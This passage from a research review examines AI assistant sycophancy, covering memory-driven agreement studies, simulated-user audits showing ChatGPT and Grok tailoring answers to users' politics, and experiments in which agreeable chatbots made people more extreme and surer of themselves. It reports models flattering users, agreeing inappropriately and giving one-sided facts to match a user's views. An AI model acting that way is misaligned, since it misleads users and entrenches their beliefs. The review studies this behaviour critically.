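The profile was a single paragraph placed directly before the message. It raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement from about 22% to about 29%. The rate rose for all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Having a memory therefore does not necessarily cause a large increase.

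A stranger's conversation history raised agreement slightly more than the user's own, so tailoring to the user can't explain the increase. Something about personal conversation seems to make models more agreeable in general. But the effect of profiles almost disappeared when the profile belonged to somebody else, so the match between user and profile matters a great deal.

General agreeableness and tailoring would have different effects on the answers the tenant and the landlord get. If weeks of friendly chat have made both assistants more agreeable, each will more readily accept its user's claims. The tenant and the landlord will then get opposite answers only if they make opposite claims, and a neutral question would get them the same answer. Tailoring could give them different answers even to a neutral question. A researcher who compares the answers a user gets with memory on and memory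 off will count both effects as personalisation. Adding a third condition, with memory from a stranger's chats, shows how much of the change depends on the user.

SycoDrift can't show what happens with neutral questions, because every message contains a claim. The researchers also wrote each message to suit its invented author, so a matching profile is usually about the same subject as the claim. That profile may raise agreement partly by making the claim seem more credible coming from that person, such as a medical claim from someone whose profile mentions a nursing career.

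In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. But the long, neutral maths and coding text in SycoDrift slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so length alone probably didn't cause Jain and colleagues' odd result with artificial conversations. Those conversations were ordinary ChatGPT exchanges about facts and writing, and their helpful tone may have carried over into the answers. This is only a guess, because the two studies also tested different models on different tasks.

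More personal conversation did not produce more agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by 2.4 points when about a tenth of the long context was personal and the rest was neutral, by 2.6 points when half was personal, and by 1.7 points when all of it was. A profile also had less effect when more text separated it from the question. The increase it caused fell from 6.97 points to 3.87 when a long neutral conversation came between them, and to 1.82 when the user's own conversations did, though these may already have contained much of the same information.

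Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect these effects to be smaller in ordinary use, because the invented people in their study express preferences more plainly and consistently than real people do. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have changed the results in either direction.

### When adapting to the user is legitimate

Memory is useful because it can change an answer that should depend on who is asking. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks which flash equipment to buy. Without memory, ChatGPT lists general compatibility rules, and with memory it recommends a part that fits the user's camera. Similarly, a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones.

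A rent cap's effects on rents and construction do not depend on who asks about them, so an assistant should give a tenant and a landlord the same predictions. If the landlord owns twelve flats, the assistant has good reason to tell him how to register his rents, but his belief that caps ruin housing is not evidence that they do. Whether to vote for the cap is a harder question because the answer depends partly on the voter's values. The assistant can fit its advice to those values without changing its predictions.

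A measure of reinforcement should score the arguments in an answer separately from the personal advice. In an invented example, a tenant and a landlord ask an assistant about rent caps, and researchers check each answer against a list of four well-supported points, two on each side. The tenant's answer covers all four and adds advice on challenging a rent increase. The landlord's answer covers both points against the cap but only one in favour, and adds advice on registering rents. The difference in advice is legitimate, so only the missing point counts as reinforcement, even though every sentence in the landlord's answer is true.

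Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader solves part of this problem, but it needs a reference answer, so they don't extend it to questions of taste or values. Bensal and colleagues show why a measure must allow for users who are right. When the stored belief was correct, memory led models to correct 72% to 87% of their initially wrong answers to moral questions and about 40% of those to scientific questions. A test that measured only how strongly memory influenced the answers would not distinguish these corrections from sycophantic errors.

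Pulipaka and colleagues add a control for the opposite failure, in which an assistant avoids sycophancy by ignoring everything stored about the user. Their benchmark has 200 questions on which the user's stored beliefs should make no difference and 100 that the assistant can answer well only by using a memory. Across 18 models, the median failure rate on the first set was 97%. This rate is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. A more informative result is that models that did well on one set did not reliably do well on the other, so a developer could improve an assistant's use of memory without making it better at ignoring irrelevant beliefs. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) makes finer distinctions, testing whether an assistant appropriately ignores a memory, limits its influence, updates it or uses it.

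OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on three published goals, which are carrying facts forward, following preferences and keeping up with changes in the user's life. None of them covers keeping a user's beliefs out of answers where they are irrelevant. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's score for following preferences as 55.3% in 2025 and 71.3% in 2026.

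Some users may want answers that share their politics. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that ChatGPT should take a middle position by default but that users should be able to make it "super woke" or conservative. Users who ask for a conservative assistant have chosen its slant, as they might choose a newspaper, so this is closer to selective exposure than to a filter bubble. It could still strengthen their views. But a slant that the assistant inferred from their chats would be harder to notice or correct, so a study of personalisation should record whether the user chose the slant or the assistant inferred it.

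## Audits that compare answers given to simulated users

Jain and colleagues couldn't choose what their students told the assistant. Most researchers who compare answers between users avoid this problem by inventing the users. Two analyses of this kind from March 2026 seem to contradict each other. One concluded that ChatGPT and Grok lean towards whatever politics a user reveals, while the other concluded that the leading assistants draw people away from political extremes.

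### The steps of an audit

A sock-puppet audit of an assistant's answers about the rent cap would go like this.

1. The researchers write the personas: a tenant who supports the cap, a landlord who opposes it, and a user about whom the assistant knows nothing.
2. They let the assistant learn who it is talking to. They can put a sentence in its instructions, save facts to its memory, paste in a scripted conversation, or have a second language model play the user live.
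3. They ask the same question in the same words on behalf of every persona.
4. They repeat this many times in new chats.
5. They score how far each answer leans for or against the cap, ideally without knowing which persona received it.
6. They compare the personas' average scores and check the difference against the variation between runs of a single persona.

In step 2, a script gives every run the same conversation up to the question, so the researchers know exactly what the assistant was responding to. A live simulated user can react to the assistant's replies, as real people do, but then every conversation is different and the final answer depends on the whole exchange. Neither method gives the persona a real person's history, which the counterfactual bots on YouTube had.

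An audit can detect smaller differences if it collects more answers per persona. Suppose the scores for answers to each persona have a standard deviation of 2 points on the scale from −10 to +10. With one answer per persona, the difference between the tenant's score and the landlord's has a standard error of 2.8 points, which is too large to reliably detect a real gap of 1 point. With 100 answers per persona, the standard error falls to 0.28 points and the same gap is easy to detect.

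### Simulated users who argue

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, audited Grok and ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the users live, using five political personas: a right-wing populist, a mainstream conservative, a centrist, a mainstream liberal and an anti-establishment progressive. It played each persona in each of three tones (confrontational, curious and sympathetic), and the researchers ran each of the fifteen combinations 100 times. The personas discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, and voiced opinions but never named their ideology.

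After these discussions, the researchers asked six factual questions in the same chat, always with the same wording. This comes close to the fixed-question test, because the user's opinions appeared only in earlier messages. One question was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT clearly denied this in more than 85% of its answers to centrists and liberals, but in only about 60% to 70% of its answers to the right-wing populist. Its other answers to him tended to hedge, for instance by acknowledging "concerns" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. Grok's rate of clear denials fell from about 75% for liberals to 65% for the populist.

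The other two open questions produced almost no difference between personas. ChatGPT denied practically every time that vaccines do more harm than good, and it attributed global warming to human activity for all five personas. When the researchers asked instead for a confidence level from 0 to 100, the answers varied more with the persona. ChatGPT's confidence that the 2020 election was secure differed even between the two conservative personas. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that assistants adapt where a question leaves room for hedging. If so, questions with settled answers will understate how much assistants adapt on a matter like the rent cap, where they can hedge freely.

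Recommendations differed between personas far more than factual claims did. Grok made 95% of its recommendations of news outlets on the right to the two conservative personas, and 81% of its recommendations of outlets on the left to the two liberal ones, as classified by the ratings company AllSides. ChatGPT followed the same pattern, but it recommended liberal and centrist outlets more widely, while Grok recommended conservative outlets, particularly Fox News, more widely. Some of this tailoring is legitimate because the choice of newspaper is partly a matter of taste, but it also affects what the user reads next.

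ChatGPT also tailored its recommendations on subjects with no political content. The progressive persona received 39% of its recommendations for health-food restaurants, compared with the 20% each persona would get in an even split. The right-wing populist received 66% of its recommendations of George Orwell. Results like these are good evidence that the assistant infers things about the user and tailors its answers to them, but not that it agrees with the user about anything.

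### Who decides that the assistant agreed?

The most quoted result, from *AI Pandering*, is that the assistants moved towards endorsing the persona's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations. This figure depends heavily on how the researchers set up the simulated user. They told it to debate the assistant and try to change its mind, then end the chat with the codeword GOODDRAGON once it had convinced the assistant, or BADDRAGON if it decided it never would.

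The simulated user was therefore both a participant and the judge, and its temperament affected the score. Bisbee and colleagues write that confrontational personas drew the strongest pandering. Yet in four of the five political groups, the confrontational persona declared agreement least often, at rates between 50% and 89%. A persona told to be impatient with weak arguments is probably less likely to declare agreement, whatever the assistant says. The codewords also could not record partial agreement.

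Agreement was sometimes warranted too. The right-wing populist's list of beliefs included the claim that people have a right to question official medical advice, and the mainstream liberal's included the claim that medical professionals should determine vaccine safety. These claims are compatible, so high rates of agreement with both users don't prove that an assistant contradicted itself.

The instruction to persuade is a further difficulty because an assistant may give way to arguments regardless of who makes them. Researchers could test for this by having a landlord argue for the cap in the tenant's exact words. If the assistant agreed with him as readily as with her, it would be yielding to the argument rather than adapting to the person. Bisbee and colleagues did not run such a comparison.

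GPT-4o was used to check whether the simulated user had drifted towards the assistant. It rated the persona as having held its position in more than 85% of conversations for most combinations of persona, tone and topic. The persona abandoned its position most often as a curious centrist discussing elections, but only in 11% of those conversations, so most of the movement was by the assistant.

A second measure of agreement doesn't use the codewords. The researchers converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the assistant's replies were to the user's messages. The replies were more similar to the messages they answered than to messages from other conversations with the same persona on the same topic, so shared vocabulary about the topic can't be the whole explanation. But a good rebuttal also resembles the message it rebuts, so the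 measure can't distinguish agreeing with the user's points from merely addressing them. The similarity rose by only 0.0016 per turn, on a scale where identical meaning scores 1.

The researchers also labelled whether the assistant encouraged the user to act on their views. It did so, explicitly or implicitly, in 66% to 99% of conversations, depending on persona and tone.

### Stated politics and saved opinions

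An audit can avoid most of these problems by leaving out the conversation. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models at most one sentence about the user. The team, from the University of Campinas in Brazil, used language models to help write 56 pairs of opposing statements on Brazilian politics, and kept only pairs on which three other models agreed which statement was left-wing and which right-wing. Each of the 21 models rated every statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) with no information about the user, with a note that the user identifies with the left, and with a note that the user identifies with the right.

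For each pair, the researchers subtracted the rating of the left-wing statement from the rating of the right-wing one. A model's position is the average of these differences over all pairs, from −4 (furthest left) to +4 (furthest right). The "chameleon index" adds up how far the position moves for a left-wing user and for a right-wing user.

All 21 models gave answers closer to the user's politics when they had information about the user. Without it, 20 of them were left of the midpoint, some only slightly. With a right-wing user, most crossed to the right. The shifts were largest on the economy and security, and smallest on democratic institutions and on corruption and justice. A model's size did not predict how far it moved. Soares and colleagues suggest that training on approval may be responsible, but they tested only finished models, so their results can't separate that cause from others.

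The index does not detect a model that agrees with everything. If a model gives +1 to both statements in every pair, its position is 1 − 1 = 0 for every user and its index is zero. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest index, altered its responses the least. But this model agreed with more than 90% of all statements, whoever the user was, which was one of the highest rates in the study. La Banca also reports that the models left out facts that conflicted with the user's views, but the experiment could not have shown this because the models replied only with one of five fixed ratings.

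The one-sentence description is also an unnatural cue, because a model whose instructions contain only the user's politics may take them as a hint about the answer the developer wants. In ordinary use, the user's politics would be one detail among many, and the answer would be several paragraphs long. The study shows that models can adapt strongly when told a user's politics, but it probably overstates how much they adapt in ordinary use.

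Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested the ChatGPT product. They gave it four opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, either through custom instructions or by getting ChatGPT to save them as memories. They then opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT's suggestions to the simulated Republican with custom instructions included securing the border and auditing federal agencies. Its suggestions to the simulated Democrat included electoral reform and clean energy. The two got much the same answer about the effects of climate change.

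The contrast on improving America is suggestive, since neither set of opinions mentioned immigration or energy. But the researchers collected only one answer per condition for most questions, so they can't tell how much of the contrast was due to chance. Their measure of overlapping vocabulary also gives reason for caution. On average, the two Republican versions (memory and custom instructions) shared 23% of their distinct words, no more than the 24% shared by the Republican and Democratic versions with memory. The two Democratic versions shared 30%.

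ChatGPT also treated the two personas differently while the researchers were building them, before either had asked a question. It saved the Democrat's support for diversity programmes after one message. It gave the Republican counterarguments through 20 messages on the same subject and saved his view only when the researchers explicitly told it to remember.

### A pull away from the extremes

Burn-Murdoch reached a much more hopeful conclusion in his Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, which tested GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. According to the news site Hvylya, each assistant discussed 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, several times with simulated users. Half of these users had personas based on the beliefs of real respondents, and half came with no information about their politics. He matched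 users to assistants using YouGov data on which party's supporters prefer which assistant.

All the assistants nudged users away from the most extreme positions, Grok towards the centre-right and the other three towards the centre-left. Most people would therefore get answers slightly to their right from Grok and slightly to their left from the others. Burn-Murdoch found that this pattern held on average even when the assistant knew the user's leanings.

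No people took part in the conversations that the column says "nudge people". According to a critique in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch calculated each simulated user's final position as a weighted average of the user's starting position (80%) and the assistant's answer (20%). He based these weights on a study of how far assistants can persuade people. UnHerd objects that the assistants in that study had instructions to persuade, and that the study doesn't support a 20% shift for everyone.

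Averaging the user's view with the assistant's answer also guarantees part of the result, because whenever the answer is milder than the user's view, the average is milder too and is counted as moderation. The analysis did find that the assistants' answers were, on average, milder than hardliners' views. That is informative, since an assistant could have given answers as extreme as the user's view or more so, but it doesn't show whether hardliners become more moderate when they hear a milder version of their own opinion.

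### How both findings can be true

A simple formula shows why these findings are compatible. Put users and answers on the same scale, with the left below zero and the right above it. If a user's position is $u$, the position of the answer is

$$a = c + b\,u$$

The constant $c$ is the assistant's own slant, which is the same for every user. The slope $b$ is how far the answer moves when the user's political position moves by one point. If $b$ is 0, the answer doesn't depend on the user's politics, and if $b$ is 1, the answer moves as far as the user's position does. The table shows the answers that users at −2 and +2 get when $c$ is −0.2.

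| Slope $b$ | User at −2 hears | User at +2 hears | Distance between the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −1.0 | +0.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | −2.6 | +2.2 | 4.8 |

In the second row, each user gets an answer milder than their own view, as Burn-Murdoch found. But the two answers are still 1.6 points apart, and each is on its user's side of zero, as Bisbee and colleagues would expect. The assistant gives both users answers more extreme than their own views only in the third row.

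The formula also reproduces the different effects on moderates and hardliners. With $c$ at −0.2 and $b$ at 0.4, a user at about −0.33 hears exactly their own view. Users to the right of that point hear something further left than their own view, and users to the left of it hear something further right. Burn-Murdoch describes this pattern for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

The audits measure different parts of the formula. Burn-Murdoch compared answers with the user's own position, which shows whether the answers are milder than the user's views and which way the assistant leans overall. Both Bisbee et al. and the Campinas team compared answers given to different users, which shows whether $b$ is above zero. When a model moves left for left-wing users and right for right-wing ones, the chameleon index is the distance in the last column of the table. The index can't show whether the answers are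 milder than the users' views, because the prompts call users left-wing or right-wing without specifying how far left or right they are.

Tests that give the assistant no information about the user measure only $c$, but a personalised echo chamber depends on $b$. In the Danish test that the University of Copenhagen describes in *Researchers* (2026), several leading models were given no background information before taking positions on statements from voting-advice questionnaires. In another 2026 test, reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning answers 43% of the time and presented both sides the other 57%. An assistant could have a $c$ of zero on such tests and still tell the tenant and the landlord opposite things.

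One part of *AI Pandering* fits the same line to real conversations. The researchers took 7,674 political chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They counted politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored the user's and the assistant's wording from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). They left out chats where the user had asked for a particular political perspective. The best-fitting line had a constant of −0.006 and a slope of 0.32, and the slope hardly changed when they controlled for topic, country and model version. ChatGPT's wording therefore typically leaned the same way as the user's, but less strongly.

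However, the slope was higher, at 0.42, when the researchers compared different chats by the same user. Many of these users switched between liberal and conservative wording from chat to chat, and ChatGPT's wording changed with theirs. This is another form of the narrow search effect, so the result is weak evidence on whether assistants would answer a neutral question differently for different people.

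Whether an intermediate slope does harm depends on how people respond to an answer that supports their side but is milder than their own view. With Burn-Murdoch's 20% weight, the users at −2 and +2 in the second row end at −1.8 and +1.72, a little closer together. But if people treat any support for their side as a further reason to believe it, and add 20% of the answer's position to their own, they end at −2.2 and +2.12, further apart. The answers are identical in both cases, so only experiments on people can show which rule is closer to the truth.

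A developer could reduce the slope by making answers depend less on the user at the start of a conversation. In Fortune (2025), Cen, who worked on an MIT audit of 16 million chatbot answers about an election, suggests that assistants start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the conversation shape it from there. This would reduce the slope in the first answer, but later answers could still drift towards the user.

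### Do simulated users resemble real ones?

Simulated users express their politics more clearly than most people do. Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge that theirs argued more coherently and consistently than real users, who often ask one short question and leave. Because an assistant can easily infer such a persona's politics, the researchers treat their estimates as an upper limit. They searched several hundred thousand WildChat conversations and found only 3 users who explicitly called themselves conservative and 39 who called themselves liberal.

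A language model may also portray some kinds of people badly. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer a political questionnaire in the roles of 200,000 invented people. Most answers fell in the left-libertarian part of the scale, although larger models covered a wider range of views. Personas with explicit political instructions, like those in the two March analyses, should cluster less. They could still be caricatures, and an assistant may treat a caricatured landlord differently from a real one.

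The best way to check is to ask the same questions from real users' accounts. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each participant logged in to their own account, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations, for example of films, restaurants or companies. The other four were benchmark questions about medicine and ethics. The researchers also sent the prompts to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the developers' programming interfaces, with no information about any user.

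The model's answers varied much more across real accounts than when it answered without a user. Asked to recommend companies, it named Tesla in 93% of its answers without a user and 35% of its answers to real accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. On one medical question, it gave all four possible answers across the real accounts, including the three wrong ones. Tests run without logging in can therefore misrepresent what people see.

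Wang and colleagues also tried three kinds of simulated user: one with a randomly chosen conversation history from WildChat, one with the parts of such histories most relevant to the question, and one with a written profile. The two kinds with histories received less varied answers than real accounts did, while those with profiles tended to receive more varied ones. This fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that a one-paragraph profile affects agreement more than a long history does. An audit that uses profiles may therefore exaggerate personalisation, while one that uses borrowed histories may understate it. Researchers could adjust their simulated users until the spread of answers matches that of real accounts.

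Some of the extra variety may come from the chat products rather than the user, because the products have hidden instructions and features that the programming interfaces lack. Wang and colleagues did not compare the real accounts with new, empty accounts on the same products, a comparison that Hannák and colleagues did make for search.

Personalisation can make answers more varied without favouring the user's views. An assistant that picked five companies at random for each person would produce extremely varied recommendations, with a slope of zero. Variety can also be low when answers depend entirely on the user's group. If an assistant gave every tenant one answer about the rent cap and every landlord the opposite one, it would produce only two answers but divide its users completely. None of the nine recommendation prompts measured agreement with a political view. To estimate the slope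 for real accounts, researchers would have to add questions like the one about the rent cap and ask each participant for their own view.

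## What agreeable assistants do to people's beliefs

An audit can show that an assistant gives users milder versions of their own opinions, but it takes an experiment on people to show whether this makes them surer of those opinions. Several teams have randomly assigned people to chatbots that agree with them, challenge them or talk about something else. People who talk to an agreeable chatbot end up surer that they are right than people who talk to a challenging one, whether the subject is politics or a quarrel with a friend. But in most of these experiments the researchers instructed the chatbot to agree, so there is much less evidence about assistants as companies release them.

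### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test, a set of three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot had instructions to validate their views on gun control, and another's had instructions to question those views and open people up to other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o without either instruction, and a control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, both before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5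 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal health care.

The agreeable chatbots reinforced people's beliefs, making their views more extreme and increasing their certainty. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

Accounts of the challenging chatbots differ. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports that they made conversations less enjoyable without making views less extreme, as did press accounts of the paper's first version. According to the paper's current abstract, they made users less extreme in their views and less certain of them. The current version is the better source, and it fits the results of another team's experiments with chatbots that argue back, described below. But because the result changed between versions, it probably depends on how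 the researchers analysed the data, so it deserves less confidence than the finding about agreeable chatbots.

An agreeable chatbot usually tells the landlord that his concern is understandable and also gives him reasons to think that rent caps reduce building. In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested validation and facts separately, using GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts caused the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

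This matches the earlier experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which the slant of the information affected attitudes more than a sycophantic tone did. It also complicates the idea that training on approval produces echo chambers. If people approve of an assistant mainly because it validates them, training on approval could produce a lot of flattery but little belief reinforcement. The two may be hard to separate in practice, since an assistant that has accepted the landlord's view as reasonable will probably go on to supply arguments for it. But a developer who removed only the compliments would leave the one-sided arguments, which are the more important part of the problem.

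People didn't seem to notice the slant. They preferred the agreeable chatbots, chose to talk to them when given the choice, and considered them unbiased, whereas they considered the challenging ones highly biased. This matters because somebody's opinion of the assistant determines how much its agreement should count. Suppose the landlord is 60% sure that the cap will reduce building. He thinks the assistant would agree with him 80% of the time if he were right and 30% of the time if he were wrong. When it agrees, the rules of probability tell him to become

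$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3} = 0.8$$

or 80% sure. If the assistant would in fact agree 80% of the time either way, its agreement tells him nothing and he should stay at 60%. He has reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief about the assistant, so even a careful person could be misled.

### How often assistants take the user's side

The best-known experiments on agreement are about personal quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than the humans did. They then tested the effects of agreement on 2,405 people.

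News reports have treated this figure as a ratio. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, for example, describes a model as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's point of view. The paper's chart shows that the figure is in percentage points, at least for general advice. On 3,027 questions of this kind, human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so 87% of the time on average, a difference of 48 points. If the models had been only 48% more likely to endorse the user, their average would have been 58%, but The Decoder, reading the same chart, puts even the least agreeable model at 77%. On average, the models endorsed the user about 2.2 times as often as the humans did.

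Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on two other collections. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The researchers picked only posts with that verdict, so the human rate is zero and the two rates can't be compared as a ratio. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent some documents, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. The researchers don't explain in the main text how they combined the three results into 49%, but the simple average is 48.7%.

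The percentages cover only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user did. A typical model gave such an answer to 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, so it explicitly endorsed the user in roughly a quarter of all its answers. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the remaining answers in other ways. The human advice came from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit replies, which may be blunter than a friend would be. These assistants therefore agreed with users much more than public advice-givers do, but the comparison doesn't show whether they agreed more than the people users would otherwise have asked.

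### Certainty in a quarrel

In the first two of their three experiments on people, Cheng and colleagues asked participants to imagine they had written one of four Reddit posts. Reddit readers had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writers. Participants read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the Reddit readers. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising.

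In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers wanted ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone's business. They screened out 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited because those people couldn't recall anything similar enough. The table shows the differences in average ratings between people who got agreement and people who got disapproval.

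| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the warmth of the reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are large differences for a single exchange. In the live chat, people's average rating of how right they were was about 5.2 after agreement and 4.2 after disapproval. In the imagined quarrels, people also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

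Neither a friendly tone nor the reply's supposed author changed these effects. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. The effect was larger among people who considered the adviser objective, as the calculation about the landlord would predict. The agreeing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view. This is one-sided evidence, so agreement may work much the same way in a quarrel as in politics.

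People rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions. These preferences support the first link in the chain, from approval to agreement, although they are based on what people said they would do rather than on observed behaviour.

The experiments are weaker evidence of belief reinforcement than readers might expect from the size of the effects. Participants in the first two had no view about the quarrel before they read about it, so an agreeing reply may have persuaded them of a verdict rather than reinforced one they already held. The effect was about half as large for people discussing their own lives.

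In the live chat, people did have a view, but Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) measured it only afterwards and had no neutral group for comparison. They told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The one-point difference could mean that the first chatbot made people surer of themselves, that the second made them doubt themselves, or both. Only the first effect counts as belief reinforcement. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing comparison, and they found that a neutral reply is hard to write in this setting because people often take one as a sign that they did nothing wrong.

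### Chatbots that argue back

If agreement hardens opinions, disagreement might soften them. An older worry is that disagreement hardens them too, because people who feel attacked hold their views more firmly. Hruschka and Appel tested this in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, in two experiments with 1,035 Americans.

Participants rated their positions on four issues on an 11-point scale: the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. Extremity was the distance from the middle of the scale, from 0 to 5. Each person wrote a few sentences about the issue on which they were most extreme, then exchanged at least six messages about it with GPT-4o mini, which had instructions to argue against them. Some versions of the chatbot argued bluntly. Others acknowledged the person's view, and some of these also asked questions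 about it. A control group talked to the chatbot about their experience with firefighters.

People who heard counterarguments ended with less extreme views than the control group. Across both experiments, the difference was 0.28 standard deviations with the blunt chatbot and 0.27 with the one that acknowledged people's views and asked questions, or about 0.3 points on the scale from 0 to 5. The two styles therefore had about the same effect on opinions. In the first experiment alone, the groups didn't differ significantly.

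The raw figures suggest a larger effect than this. Across all the groups, including the people who talked about firefighters, average extremity fell from 4.09 to 3.54 in the first experiment and from 4.05 to 3.42 in the second. But the researchers had picked each person's most extreme answer, and answers picked for being extreme tend to be milder when people give them again. Without the control group, it would have been easy to credit the counterarguments with the whole fall. If the same drift affects participants in experiments on agreement, it would offset some or all of any increase in extremity the chatbot caused, and a simple before-and-after comparison could miss the increase.

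The chatbot's manner did affect how people felt about their opponents. People who talked to the courteous chatbot felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them than the control group did, by 0.23 to 0.31 standard deviations depending on the measure. On a cold-to-warm scale, the gap between people who talked to the courteous chatbot and those who talked to the blunt one was larger, at 0.55, which suggests that blunt argument made people colder towards opponents even as it moderated their opinions. In the feed experiments, too, tone affected hostility more than political balance did.

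*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to doubt that people become more entrenched when challenged. In an experiment with 527 Americans, some people defended their own opinion against an AI that took the other side. They moved towards the other side by 0.43 standard deviations more than people who defended their opinion in an essay with no opponent. The estimate is rough because only 58 people wrote essays, and some of them had to argue against their own opinion.

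A chatbot can make political views a little less extreme, at least for the length of an experiment. This is evidence against the fear that conversations with AI inevitably polarise people, but it doesn't contradict the experiments on agreement. Hruschka and Appel didn't test an agreeable chatbot, and they told theirs to behave in a way that most users wouldn't ask for and that Rathje and colleagues' participants considered biased. Hruschka and Appel's participants also began at about 4.1 out of 5, so they had far more room to become moderate than to become extreme. An agreeable chatbot that pushed just as hard in the other direction would have produced a smaller effect.

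### Instructed and default agreement

Nearly all these results come from chatbots that researchers instructed to agree with users, which makes it hard to tell from them whether ChatGPT or Claude reinforces its users' beliefs. Such instructions can produce a very strong contrast. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), researchers set some chatbots to be highly sycophantic and others to be much less so, and the people who read or talked to them rated the two kinds 2.32 standard deviations apart. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person's rating of the first kind would exceed a randomly chosen person's rating of the second about 95% of the time. Two versions of a commercial assistant are unlikely to differ that much.

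The size of the measured effect also depends on which groups are compared. In an invented example, people start out 60% sure of an opinion. Afterwards they are 54% sure if the chatbot challenged them, 60% if it talked about pets, 62% if it was an ordinary assistant and 68% if it was told to agree. The difference between the agreeing chatbot and the challenging one is 14 points, but between the agreeing chatbot and the chat about pets it is 8. The ordinary assistant's effect is 2 points, and to measure it, a study has to compare people who discussed the subject with an ordinary assistant to people who didn't.

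| Study | Told to agree | Default | Told to challenge | Unrelated chat or none | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Yes | Two of three experiments | Yes | Yes | Political extremity and certainty |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | Feeling in the right |
| Hall and Hart | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Liking and engagement |
| Hruschka and Appel | No | No | Yes | Yes | Political extremity |
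| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Decisions in short tasks |

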